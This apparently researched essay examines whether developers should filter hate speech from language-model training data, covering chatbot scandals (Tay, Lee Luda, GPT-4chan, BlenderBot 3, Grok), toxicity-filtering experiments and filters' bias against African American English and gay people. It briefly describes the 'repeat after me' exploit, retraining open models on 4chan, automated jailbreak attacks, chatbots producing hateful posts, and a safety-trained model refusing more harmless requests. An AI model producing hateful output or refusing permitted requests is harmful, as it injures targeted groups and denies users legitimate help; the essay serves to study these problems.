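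Waldron wants the law to protect people's standing and leave their beliefs open to attack. The reviewer finds this line hard to draw. Waldron would let people call the economic views of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, preposterous, but he considers publishing that Tea Party politicians can't be trusted with public money to be group defamation. If philosophers disagree about such cases, a classifier will not settle them reliably. Waldron's argument therefore best supports a narrow filter for text that denies people's equal standing, and is a poor reason to remove harsh criticism of a religion or a party.

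Some of the people at risk never use a chatbot. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a language model to write clinical notes. If the model has learned to understate some patients' pain, its notes could affect their treatment even if they contain no offensive words. A guardrail that detects slurs would miss this bias, and a hate-speech filter would probably leave most of its cause in the training data.

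Filtering also moves some of the harm to the workers who label examples for classifiers. Ziems and colleagues raise concerns about the mental health of people who look at disturbing material all day.

### Developers answer for their products

A company chooses what its chatbot learns from and earns money from the result, so it is reasonable to hold the company responsible for what the chatbot writes. Nobody has a right to be included in the training data. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people whose writing is in web datasets never agreed to its use and don't know about it. On this view, a developer who leaves out a racist forum needs no more justification than a publisher who rejects a manuscript.

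Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that machine-written text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. People can confront or sue a person who writes a slur, but a model can't take responsibility for one, so perhaps nobody will unless its developer does.

Developers have sometimes tried to pass part of the responsibility to users. According to Meta AI (2022), people who wanted to try its BlenderBot 3 chatbot had to acknowledge that it might make offensive statements and agree not to provoke any on purpose. In a commentary on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, collected in the AI Incident Database, one writer rejects this kind of defence. People always test the limits of new software, the writer argues, and Twitter was already known for harassment, so a bot that users could teach to be racist was badly designed.

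The comparison with a publisher has a limit. A publisher may reject any particular manuscript, but one that rejected every manuscript by a woman would be treating women unfairly, even though no individual woman had a right to publication. Similarly, a filter that removes most writing by gay men may leave them with a chatbot that is bad at interpreting what they say. If developers are responsible for their products, they are also responsible for the effects of filtering. On this argument, developers are allowed to filter, but only the harm of hateful output could make it their duty.

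### Users can remove later safeguards

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. They can then leave out the guardrail, write a new system prompt and undo much of the post-training by training the model a little further. Supporters of filtering conclude that developers should filter out hateful text before training, because a downloader can't switch on something the model never learned.

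*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "report card" for every pretraining dataset. The card would give the spread of safety scores in a sample of the data and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens, by category. Someone choosing between two public models could then compare their training data.

However, anyone who can undo post-training can also undo filtering by training the model on hateful text. Restoring some kinds of dangerous knowledge this way could take a lot of specialised data and computing power, but hateful writing is free, plentiful and easy to imitate. Filtering therefore offers little protection against people who want a hateful chatbot. It is more useful to people who don't want one, such as a small company that builds a product on a downloaded model and forgets to add safeguards.

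The argument is even weaker for models that run only on the developer's servers, because users may find ways around a guardrail but can't remove it.

### What went wrong in five scandals

People often cite chatbot scandals as proof that developers should filter their data. Five of the best-known cases had quite different causes.

| Chatbot | Main cause | Would filtering the original training data have helped? |
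|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Learning from users | Very little |
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Training data and stored replies | Yes |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Deliberate further training | No |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Pretraining data or web search | Partly |
| Grok, 2025 | Instructions from the developer | Probably not much |

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within 16 hours. Microsoft had filtered Tay's data, which it described as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" (The Verge, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). Many of the worst tweets were copies of users' words, because Tay would repeat anything after a user typed "repeat after me". Others were its own, including a claim that the comedian Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An outside expert, quoted in another article in the AI Incident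 Database, said the system kept taking in new data, including users' exact conversations.

Microsoft needed to filter what Tay learned after its launch. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this problem, in which a model's error rate rose from 4% to 31% when half of the simulated users were trolls. Removing suspicious messages one by one reduced the rate to 19%, and also considering each user's overall behavior reduced it to 12%.

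The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew it in January 2021 after it made hateful remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab had trained Luda on private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed their relationships. Luda also selected its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences that real women had written.

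Luda is the clearest case for filtering, since it could not have used a sentence that Scatter Lab had deleted from its store of sentences. But a filter would still have missed some of the problem, because a sentence like "I really hate them" is harmless when it is about mosquitoes but hateful as an answer to a question about lesbians.

In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, a public model, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is full of racist abuse. He then let it post thousands of messages there. He wanted the model to write like the board's users, so cleaner pretraining data would not have stopped him. The case shows how easily someone can train a model on hateful text after its developer has published it.

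Within days of its release in August 2022, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president, Fortune (2022) reported. Meta said that the chatbot learned from conversations, but Shuster and colleagues explain that Meta did not update the model while people were talking to it and planned to retrain it later, in large batches. This was therefore probably not a repeat of Tay, which picked up offensive language from its users.

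That leaves the pretraining data, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions, and the web pages the chatbot looked up during conversations. Filtering the Reddit text might have reduced the stereotypes, but would not have affected the web pages. The claim about Trump could have come from articles that were accurate when written, which no hate-speech filter would remove.

The problem was also fairly rare. The Algemeiner's *Meta’s Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews ‘Unacceptable’ Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (2022) reports Meta's figure that users had flagged 0.11% of responses as inappropriate, or about 290 of the 260,000 messages covered by feedback. However, only a quarter of participants had given feedback. The users were much ruder. Paid workers who rated a sample of conversations with a smaller version of the chatbot for Shuster and colleagues found about 13% of the human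 messages rude or inappropriate.

BlenderBot 3 also responded badly to hateful statements from users. A Cambridge researcher, writing in The Conversation, asked it to agree that Black people were inferior. It replied that it didn't know about that and asked what he did to relax. He and a student had further trained an existing model on a small set of example replies so that it disputed such claims. Filtering pretraining data would not have taught BlenderBot 3 to dispute them.

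On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to its system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In its apology, xAI blamed other instructions, active for about 16 hours, which told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist users, and that the underlying model was not at fault.

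xAI had an interest in blaming something that it could fix quickly, but the timing supports its account, since the posts followed the new instructions and xAI dealt with the problem by removing them. The instructions did not mention Hitler, though. Grok must have taken that material from its training data or from the posts it was reading, so a model that had seen less neo-Nazi writing might have produced a milder version. Filtering could not have removed all of the material without doing real damage. Any chatbot that can answer questions about the Second World War has to know who Hitler was, and "MechaHitler" is a villain whom players fight in an old video game about killing Nazis.

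## Does filtering make chatbots less hateful, and what does it cost?

Experiments largely agree that filtering makes a language model less likely to write toxic text before post-training. It is much less certain that the finished chatbot is less hateful, because post-training changes the model and may work better on one that has learned toxic language well. Filtering also reduces the model's ability to recognise hate speech, which matters if it is used for moderation.

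### Less toxic text before post-training

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. The filters removed every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, leaving 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. The score is meant to be the probability that a text is toxic, so all three filters were very strict, and the strictest removed even documents rated 94% likely to be harmless.

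The researchers then had each model write 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences from the web. A model failed on an opening if at least one of its 25 continuations scored above 0.5. With harmless openings, the standard model failed 44% of the time and the most strictly filtered one failed 17% of the time. With toxic openings, the figures were 87% and 41%.

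Strict filtering cut toxic output by more than half, but a model trained on text with almost no toxic content still produced something toxic for four in ten toxic prompts. Without post-training, a model tends to continue in the tone of the prompt.

Human raters also found less toxicity after filtering. When the openings were tweets, the raters' average toxicity score (where 1 means that every rater called a continuation toxic) fell from about 0.1 for the standard model to between 0.02 and 0.04 for the most strictly filtered one. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 continuations per model and type of tweet.

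Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested milder filters on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They started from a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter and removed documents with Perspective toxicity scores above a cutoff, testing five cutoffs. They also tried removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on all the documents.

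| Documents removed | Share of text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

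Removing only the documents that were almost certainly toxic did not measurably reduce toxic output. Halving toxic output required discarding 39% of the text, and Perspective itself rated more than a third of the discarded text as more likely harmless than toxic. C4's old word list did slightly worse than a classifier. It removed 21% of the documents and cut toxic output by 25.6%, about as much as the classifier did by removing 14%.

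Quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits the earlier finding that such filters let through a lot of harmful text. Longpre and colleagues also found that books were among the best-written sources and the most toxic in a second dataset, the Pile. Leaving out books reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while leaving out Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%.

### The cost to general ability

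In the DeepMind experiment, the most strictly filtered model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters. Filtering lowered its accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage from a story. Yet human raters saw hardly any difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was.

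Longpre and colleagues found much smaller losses, at most 2.7% on average across about 30 question-answering datasets, and thought that some of the loss might come from having less text. But the amount of text can't be the only factor, because when they used a quality filter instead and discarded 54% of C4, the model answered questions slightly better than one trained on the full dataset.

A cleaner test replaces whatever the filter removes, so that every model trains on the same amount of text. Coalson and colleagues did this in the same experiments that tested negative weights for toxic tokens. With a toxicity filter, their billion-parameter model scored 49.1% on LAMBADA, compared with 50.9% without it, and was very slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. They had removed toxic passages from both tests, so these results don't show how well the model handled toxic text.

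Moderate filtering therefore probably does little harm to a model's performance if the developer has enough clean text to replace what is removed. Performance on LAMBADA may have dropped because its passages are narrative, and a toxicity filter is likely to remove a lot of fiction, in which characters swear at and threaten each other.

### The cost to recognising hate speech

A model pretrained on little hate speech is worse at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues pretrained several models, then trained each one further on labelled examples from several hate-speech datasets and tested it on new examples. They scored each model on how reliably it ranked a toxic text above a harmless one, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

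The strictest filter made little difference on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle, mostly implicit insults to minorities, where the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest version of DynaHate, which contains examples designed to fool hate-speech detectors, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. All the models had received the same further training, so the examples in that training did not make up for what the filter had removed.

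The model whose developers had removed the least toxic text and kept the most toxic scored best on every dataset. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise recognising toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic output later by other means. This is sensible for a general-purpose model. A chatbot that only helps people write birthday messages has less need to recognise elaborate hate speech, though it still has to notice when a user asks for a racist message.

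### When more toxic text made a model less toxic

Toxic text in the training data might also help the developer control the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan.

Their explanation starts from how a model represents concepts. As the model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, the further the activations lie in the "toxic" direction, the more toxic the text probably is.

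A model has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. They overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the toxic direction overlaps with the direction for, say, informal speech, then pushing the activations away from toxicity also makes the model worse at informal speech. Li and colleagues measured this overlap as

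entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and a value of 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept.

They first studied a tiny model with four dimensions, which had to learn 12 simple sequences. With *N* sequences and *M* dimensions, the average entanglement cannot be lower than √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 here. It was about 0.8 for sequences that appeared often. Rare sequences were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that of the others as the researchers added more examples. A plausible reason is that a model gains little from reserving space for sequences it rarely has to predict.

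If toxicity behaves like those rare sequences, a model trained on filtered text will mix up its representation of toxicity with those of more common concepts. To test this on a real language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They kept the C4 text constant at about 20 billion tokens and added posts from the 4chan board that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers trained each version twice.

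The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the models. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that each pass information between words. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a text is toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the version trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the version trained with none. That average gain is small, but more importantly, the 4chan version had more heads with very accurate probes.

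*Inference-time intervention* uses these heads to steer the model while it writes. The researchers selected 30 heads and, for each new token, shifted their activations away from the toxic direction by an adjustable amount. This did not change the model's parameters. The method works best if the toxic direction is distinct, because then a shift changes little besides toxicity.

The results below compare the versions with no 4chan posts and with 10%. Perspective API scored the toxicity of each version's continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

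| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model. With equally strong steering, it was less toxic on both collections. But strong steering damaged it badly. Its loss was 3.23 instead of 2.60, which means it typically gave the correct next token only about half as much probability.

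Comparing rows with a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same loss as strong steering of the other model. It produced far less toxicity on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Weak steering raised the loss of both models only a little, and the 4chan model's toxicity was then lower by more than half on ToxiGen (16.3 against 36.3) and by about a fifth on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 24.8). The benefit is real but depends heavily on the test, possibly in part because the researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen texts.

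The steered models were least toxic when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan posts. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% with 20%, and fell back to 31.4% with 25%. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models, and they call 25% an exaggerated amount that they don't recommend.

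Toxic training data also helped with more common methods than inference-time intervention, which is a research technique. Instructing the model to be respectful lowered its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 29.1 if it had been trained on 4chan posts, and from 41.4 to 32.1 if it had not. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. After DPO, the score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the model without 4chan posts and 13.0 for the model with 10%. Toxic data helped much less with ordinary training on example answers, where the scores were 28.0 and 25.8 respectively.

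The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated strings of text meant to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the model trained without 4chan posts and on 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they claim a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. The smallest amount of 4chan data they added was 5% of the training data, whereas Mendu and colleagues estimated that only 0.2% of Common Crawl pages promote hate or violence. A developer who merely stops filtering web text will end up with far less than 5%, and the experiment can't show whether 0.2% is enough to help.

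The "clean" data in the 4chan experiment was ordinary C4, which Welbl and colleagues had filtered further. They also tried steering, with an older method. Given toxic openings, the steered standard model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries 76% of the time, compared with 37% for the steered model trained with the strictest filter. So removing text from C4 helped in one experiment, and adding 4chan to C4 helped in the other. The experiments used different models and steering methods, so it's hard to say how much toxic text a developer should include.

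### Filtering together with rewriting

The researchers behind *Safety Pretraining* agree that deletion alone loses valuable information, but they prefer to rewrite harmful text instead of leaving it as it is. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, SafeLM, and combined several methods:

- A classifier, trained on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, helped to score web text for harm from 0 to 5.
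- Another language model rewrote harmful pages with an explanation of what was wrong. One page held a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons, and into articles with a moral lesson.
- They inserted a special tag into harmful passages. While SafeLM writes, a search procedure favours continuations after which the tag is unlikely to appear.

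Together, these methods reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard language tests, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. The harmful requests covered fraud, hacking and other subjects as well as discrimination, so the figure is not a measure of hate speech.

The improvement also came from the combination of safety measures, and filtering alone looks much less effective. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), both the SafeLM team and Li and colleagues found that models with filtered data and safety training were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered models with the same safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on SafeLM's variants, the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining any better, and users could still mislead them by putting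 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt.

### Why filtering removes knowledge better than toxicity

Filtering is very effective at keeping some kinds of knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and did not seem to harm their other abilities.

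The models also still lacked the knowledge after the researchers trained them on the material for 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens. Earlier attempts to suppress such knowledge through post-training had failed within a few hundred steps. Teaching the models more would require specialised text, which is expensive. The researchers' dataset and tests, along with companion material on other subjects, had cost over $200,000 to make.

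O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of it. Being abusive takes no precise knowledge. A model that has learned English from novels, court reports and arguments about football can already write an insult, and learning to be kind includes learning what people find hurtful.

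They present this as speculation, and the comparison isn't quite fair because their biology filter deliberately removed too much, while hate-speech filters miss a lot. Some of the difference could therefore come from better filtering. But the DeepMind results support their idea. After filtering removed 78% of its training documents, including nearly everything Perspective might rate as toxic, a model still continued many toxic openings with more toxic text. The biology models had a similar weakness, since they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

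### Whether very large models need filters

Filtering for quality may also become less useful as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions. The filters selected English text, removed repetitive pages, required common English words, or combined such rules with a classifier for well-written pages. None of the five was designed to detect hate speech.

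Researchers trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample. They measured how well each model predicted other text, including educational articles. Small models did better when trained on the filtered versions, however long the training lasted. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the raw text, after enough passes through it.

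Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words of extra web pages into random order and added the pages to the training data. A model with 330 million parameters performed better than one trained without the shuffled pages, probably because it could still learn which words occur together. A small model did worse. The researchers think that a large enough model can keep bad text from interfering with what it learns from good text.

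This does not yet justify dropping filters, because the amount of training needed before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text grows with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues predict that reaching that point with the roughly 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

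The result mainly weakens the argument that filtering out hate speech makes a model smarter. If large models can train on bad text without losing ability, developers would have to justify a hate-speech filter by its effect on what the model writes. Mohri and colleagues did not measure that effect or try any post-training.

They also expect text that looks reliable but is wrong to remain harmful. A model trained on many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that error. In a small check of pages on subjects such as astronomy and world religions, they found that far more supported the correct answers than contradicted them. They did not check claims about ethnic groups, so this reassuring result may not extend to hate propaganda, which consists partly of false claims written to look factual.

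### How far to trust the toxicity scores

Nearly all of these results depend on automatic toxicity scores, which become less reliable as models become less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had people rate text that Perspective scored above 0.75. For models with strong measures against toxicity, the raters judged most of this text harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering to lower the score would mostly teach the model to avoid certain subjects, and particular groups would bear most of the harm.

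Researchers also often use the same classifier to filter the training data and to test the resulting model. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both, as did Longpre and colleagues. A filter removes the text its classifier flags, so a model trained on what remains will tend to score well on that classifier, even if the classifier misses other kinds of abuse.

Coalson and colleagues provide a rough check on this. They used a classifier called Detoxify for both filtering and testing, then tested again with a classifier that looks for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes without rude words. The figures show how often a model with a billion parameters produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

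| Method | Detoxify | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% |
| Word-list filter | 45% | 46% |
| Toxicity filter | 36% | 41% |
| DPO | 43% | 41% |
| Control while writing | 14% | 28% |
| Negative weights | 7% | 23% |

The toxicity filter clearly outperformed DPO on the Detoxify test, but the two performed equally well on the implicit toxicity test. Every method except the word list and DPO looked noticeably less effective on the implicit toxicity test than on Detoxify.

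Scores from different years are not comparable either, because Google changes Perspective over time. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* recalculates the scores of every method it compares for this reason. It also cites a finding that labels based on a threshold of 0.5 agree with human raters 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two very different models, but not two that both rarely produce toxic text.

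An even bigger problem is that the toxicity-filtering experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and mostly had them continue a sentence by 20 tokens. The chatbots people use are far larger, have had extensive post-training and answer questions at length. None of these researchers trained two versions of such a chatbot, with and without hate speech filtered from the training data, and compared their answers. The experiments can't show whether larger models would need less toxic text to learn what toxicity is, or would pick up more toxicity from the text a filter misses.

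### Filtering early or training later

Where researchers compared filtering the training data with controlling the output of the same model, the strongest output controls reduced toxicity more. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to score each continuation, and the model made up to four attempts until one was clean enough. With harmless openings and an unfiltered model, this reduced the frequency of toxic continuations from 44% to 5%. Discarding 78% of the training documents reduced it only to 17%. In the table from Coalson and colleagues, controlling the model as it writes did much better than either filter. This method uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic words, which slows its answers.

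Late methods also work on models that somebody else has already trained. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that text generated with GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small model, could detoxify three models of about 7 billion parameters each without separate tuning. Placing an instruction to be safe before the prompt did little for one model and failed on the other two. The procedure in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* makes small changes to the numbers that represent the user's prompt, checks whether the answer becomes less toxic, and usually stops after a few rounds. It worked on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but running a model several times for each answer takes a lot of computation.

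Combining data filtering with later methods can reduce toxicity further. When Welbl and colleagues combined their strictest filter with the output check, the model continued toxic openings with toxic text 8% of the time, compared with 31% for the check alone. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' findings. An output check uses a separate classifier, so it works even if the model represents toxicity poorly. Steering and DPO rely on the model's own representation of toxicity, which filtering may make less distinct.

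Developers can also teach good behaviour during pretraining without removing any data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial texts to the pretraining data to give a model better tendencies. The added texts complemented post-training, had only a marginal effect on general ability, and did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* was not about hate speech, but SafeLM's refusal dialogues follow a similar idea.

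For a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot on its own servers, the evidence favours light filtering followed by extensive post-training and output checks. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing the most toxic 5% of documents lowered performance by less than 1% in both recognising toxic text and answering questions. Stricter filters reduced performance more, and post-training and output checks can probably achieve the same reduction in toxicity. The evidence for deliberately adding 4chan posts comes from one small model, so adding them now would be premature. A developer could test the idea cheaply by training several small models on different data mixtures and giving them all the same post-training.

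Stricter filtering makes more sense for a developer who publishes a model without post-training, since the people who download it may add no safeguards. Li and colleagues' model with 10% 4chan posts would be a poor choice for such a release, because it was the more toxic model until it was steered. Stricter filtering may also suit a narrow product that runs on a phone, if there is no room for a second model to check the output and the product has little use for knowledge of hate speech.

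## Whose speech do the filters remove by mistake?

A light filter does a model little harm on average, but its mistakes affect some groups more than others. Researchers have repeatedly found that filters remove harmless writing more often if it is in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans use, or if it mentions gay or transgender people. Hate-speech filters are meant to protect these groups. It is harder to establish how much of their writing the filters remove, and some of the most striking figures overstate it.

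### How a harmless sentence gets flagged

Many gay people proudly call themselves "queer", but a filter with that word on its list removes their writing along with text that uses it as an insult.

A toxicity classifier could in principle tell abuse from harmless speech, but it learns from examples that people have labelled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways these examples mislead it. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. And because a lot of abuse targets minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic examples, even if the raters label every example correctly.

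Suppose that 10% of training comments are abusive, but 60% of those containing "lesbian" are. A classifier will learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. It may then give "My sister is a lesbian" a high score, because the sentence contains few other clues.

How researchers collect examples can make this worse. To build one widely used set of about 25,000 tweets, they searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, the list of slurs. Some of these words are common in friendly conversation among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows the bias that can result. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

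Classifiers can learn that a rude word is harmless if they see enough harmless uses of it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses an earlier test of four hate-speech detectors. The detectors almost never flagged swearing that insulted nobody, but they correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of sentences that used a slur about the speaker's own group in a friendly way, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing and few friendly slurs. The paper also cites a study of prominent American drag queens, who often use mock insults with each other. Many of their Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

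### African American English

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the tweets collected with HateBase terms. It wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of mostly white areas. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found a bias in the same direction every time (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

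A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its accuracy was probably higher on the tweets in African American English because raters had labelled most of them offensive and the classifier usually did too.

The labels themselves were doubtful. Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. When raters had no information about dialect, they judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told raters the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked raters to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but many had probably misread the tweets.

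*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimates that the word list used to filter C4 removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied newer datasets and filters. They estimated how much African American English was in 12 public datasets and found very little in any of them. It accounted for 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered, 0.07% in C4, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

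They then tested 16 filters that detect toxicity, judge quality or check whether a text is in English. They ran each filter on equal numbers of web pages in African American and white-aligned English, taken from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 gave the pages in African American English lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

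In a second test, Deas and colleagues compared three kinds of African American English: transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over the other two, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. Transcripts are the closest of the three to everyday speech, but few are online, so favouring them does little to keep the dialect in a dataset.

The 42% figure and the test of 16 filters share a serious problem. Both rely on a program that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary and was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check some of its results for pages in C4. Among pages the program labeled African American English with only 50% to 60% confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7%. Among those it labeled with over 90% confidence, they found them in just 23.0%. Many of the other pages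 were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The test of 16 filters used pages on which the program was at least 80% confident. Those pages came from a different dataset, but if they resembled the ones in C4, many of the low scores were justified, because a list of search terms is poor training text in any dialect. The 42% may include such lists too. The findings of Sap and colleagues are more reliable because the program is better suited to tweets, and because their classifier also flagged tweets by self-described African Americans about 1.5 times as often as tweets by self-described white people.

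The African American English that survives filtering can be distorted. Deas and colleagues' three raters thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements, such as one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 documents the program had identified shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Filtering with C4's word list had also changed the grammar of the dialect that remained. Sentences that leave out "is", such as "he running", were the dialect's most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

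But the list also did some of what it was meant to do. The raters judged that 24.5% of the texts they examined in the filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes of African Americans, and a higher share did in the unfiltered version. The comparison is rough, however, because the raters agreed with each other about stereotypes no more than chance would predict.

### Sexuality, gender and region

Words for sexual orientation were more closely linked with removal by C4's list than words for race or ethnicity. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the documents with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The list made many mistakes, but most of the documents it removed were the kind it was meant to catch. Unequal removal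 can therefore reflect both a filter's errors and the amount of pornography or abuse that mentions a group.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters remove mentions of well-known people. They found about 128,000 mentions in each of five samples of Common Crawl and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

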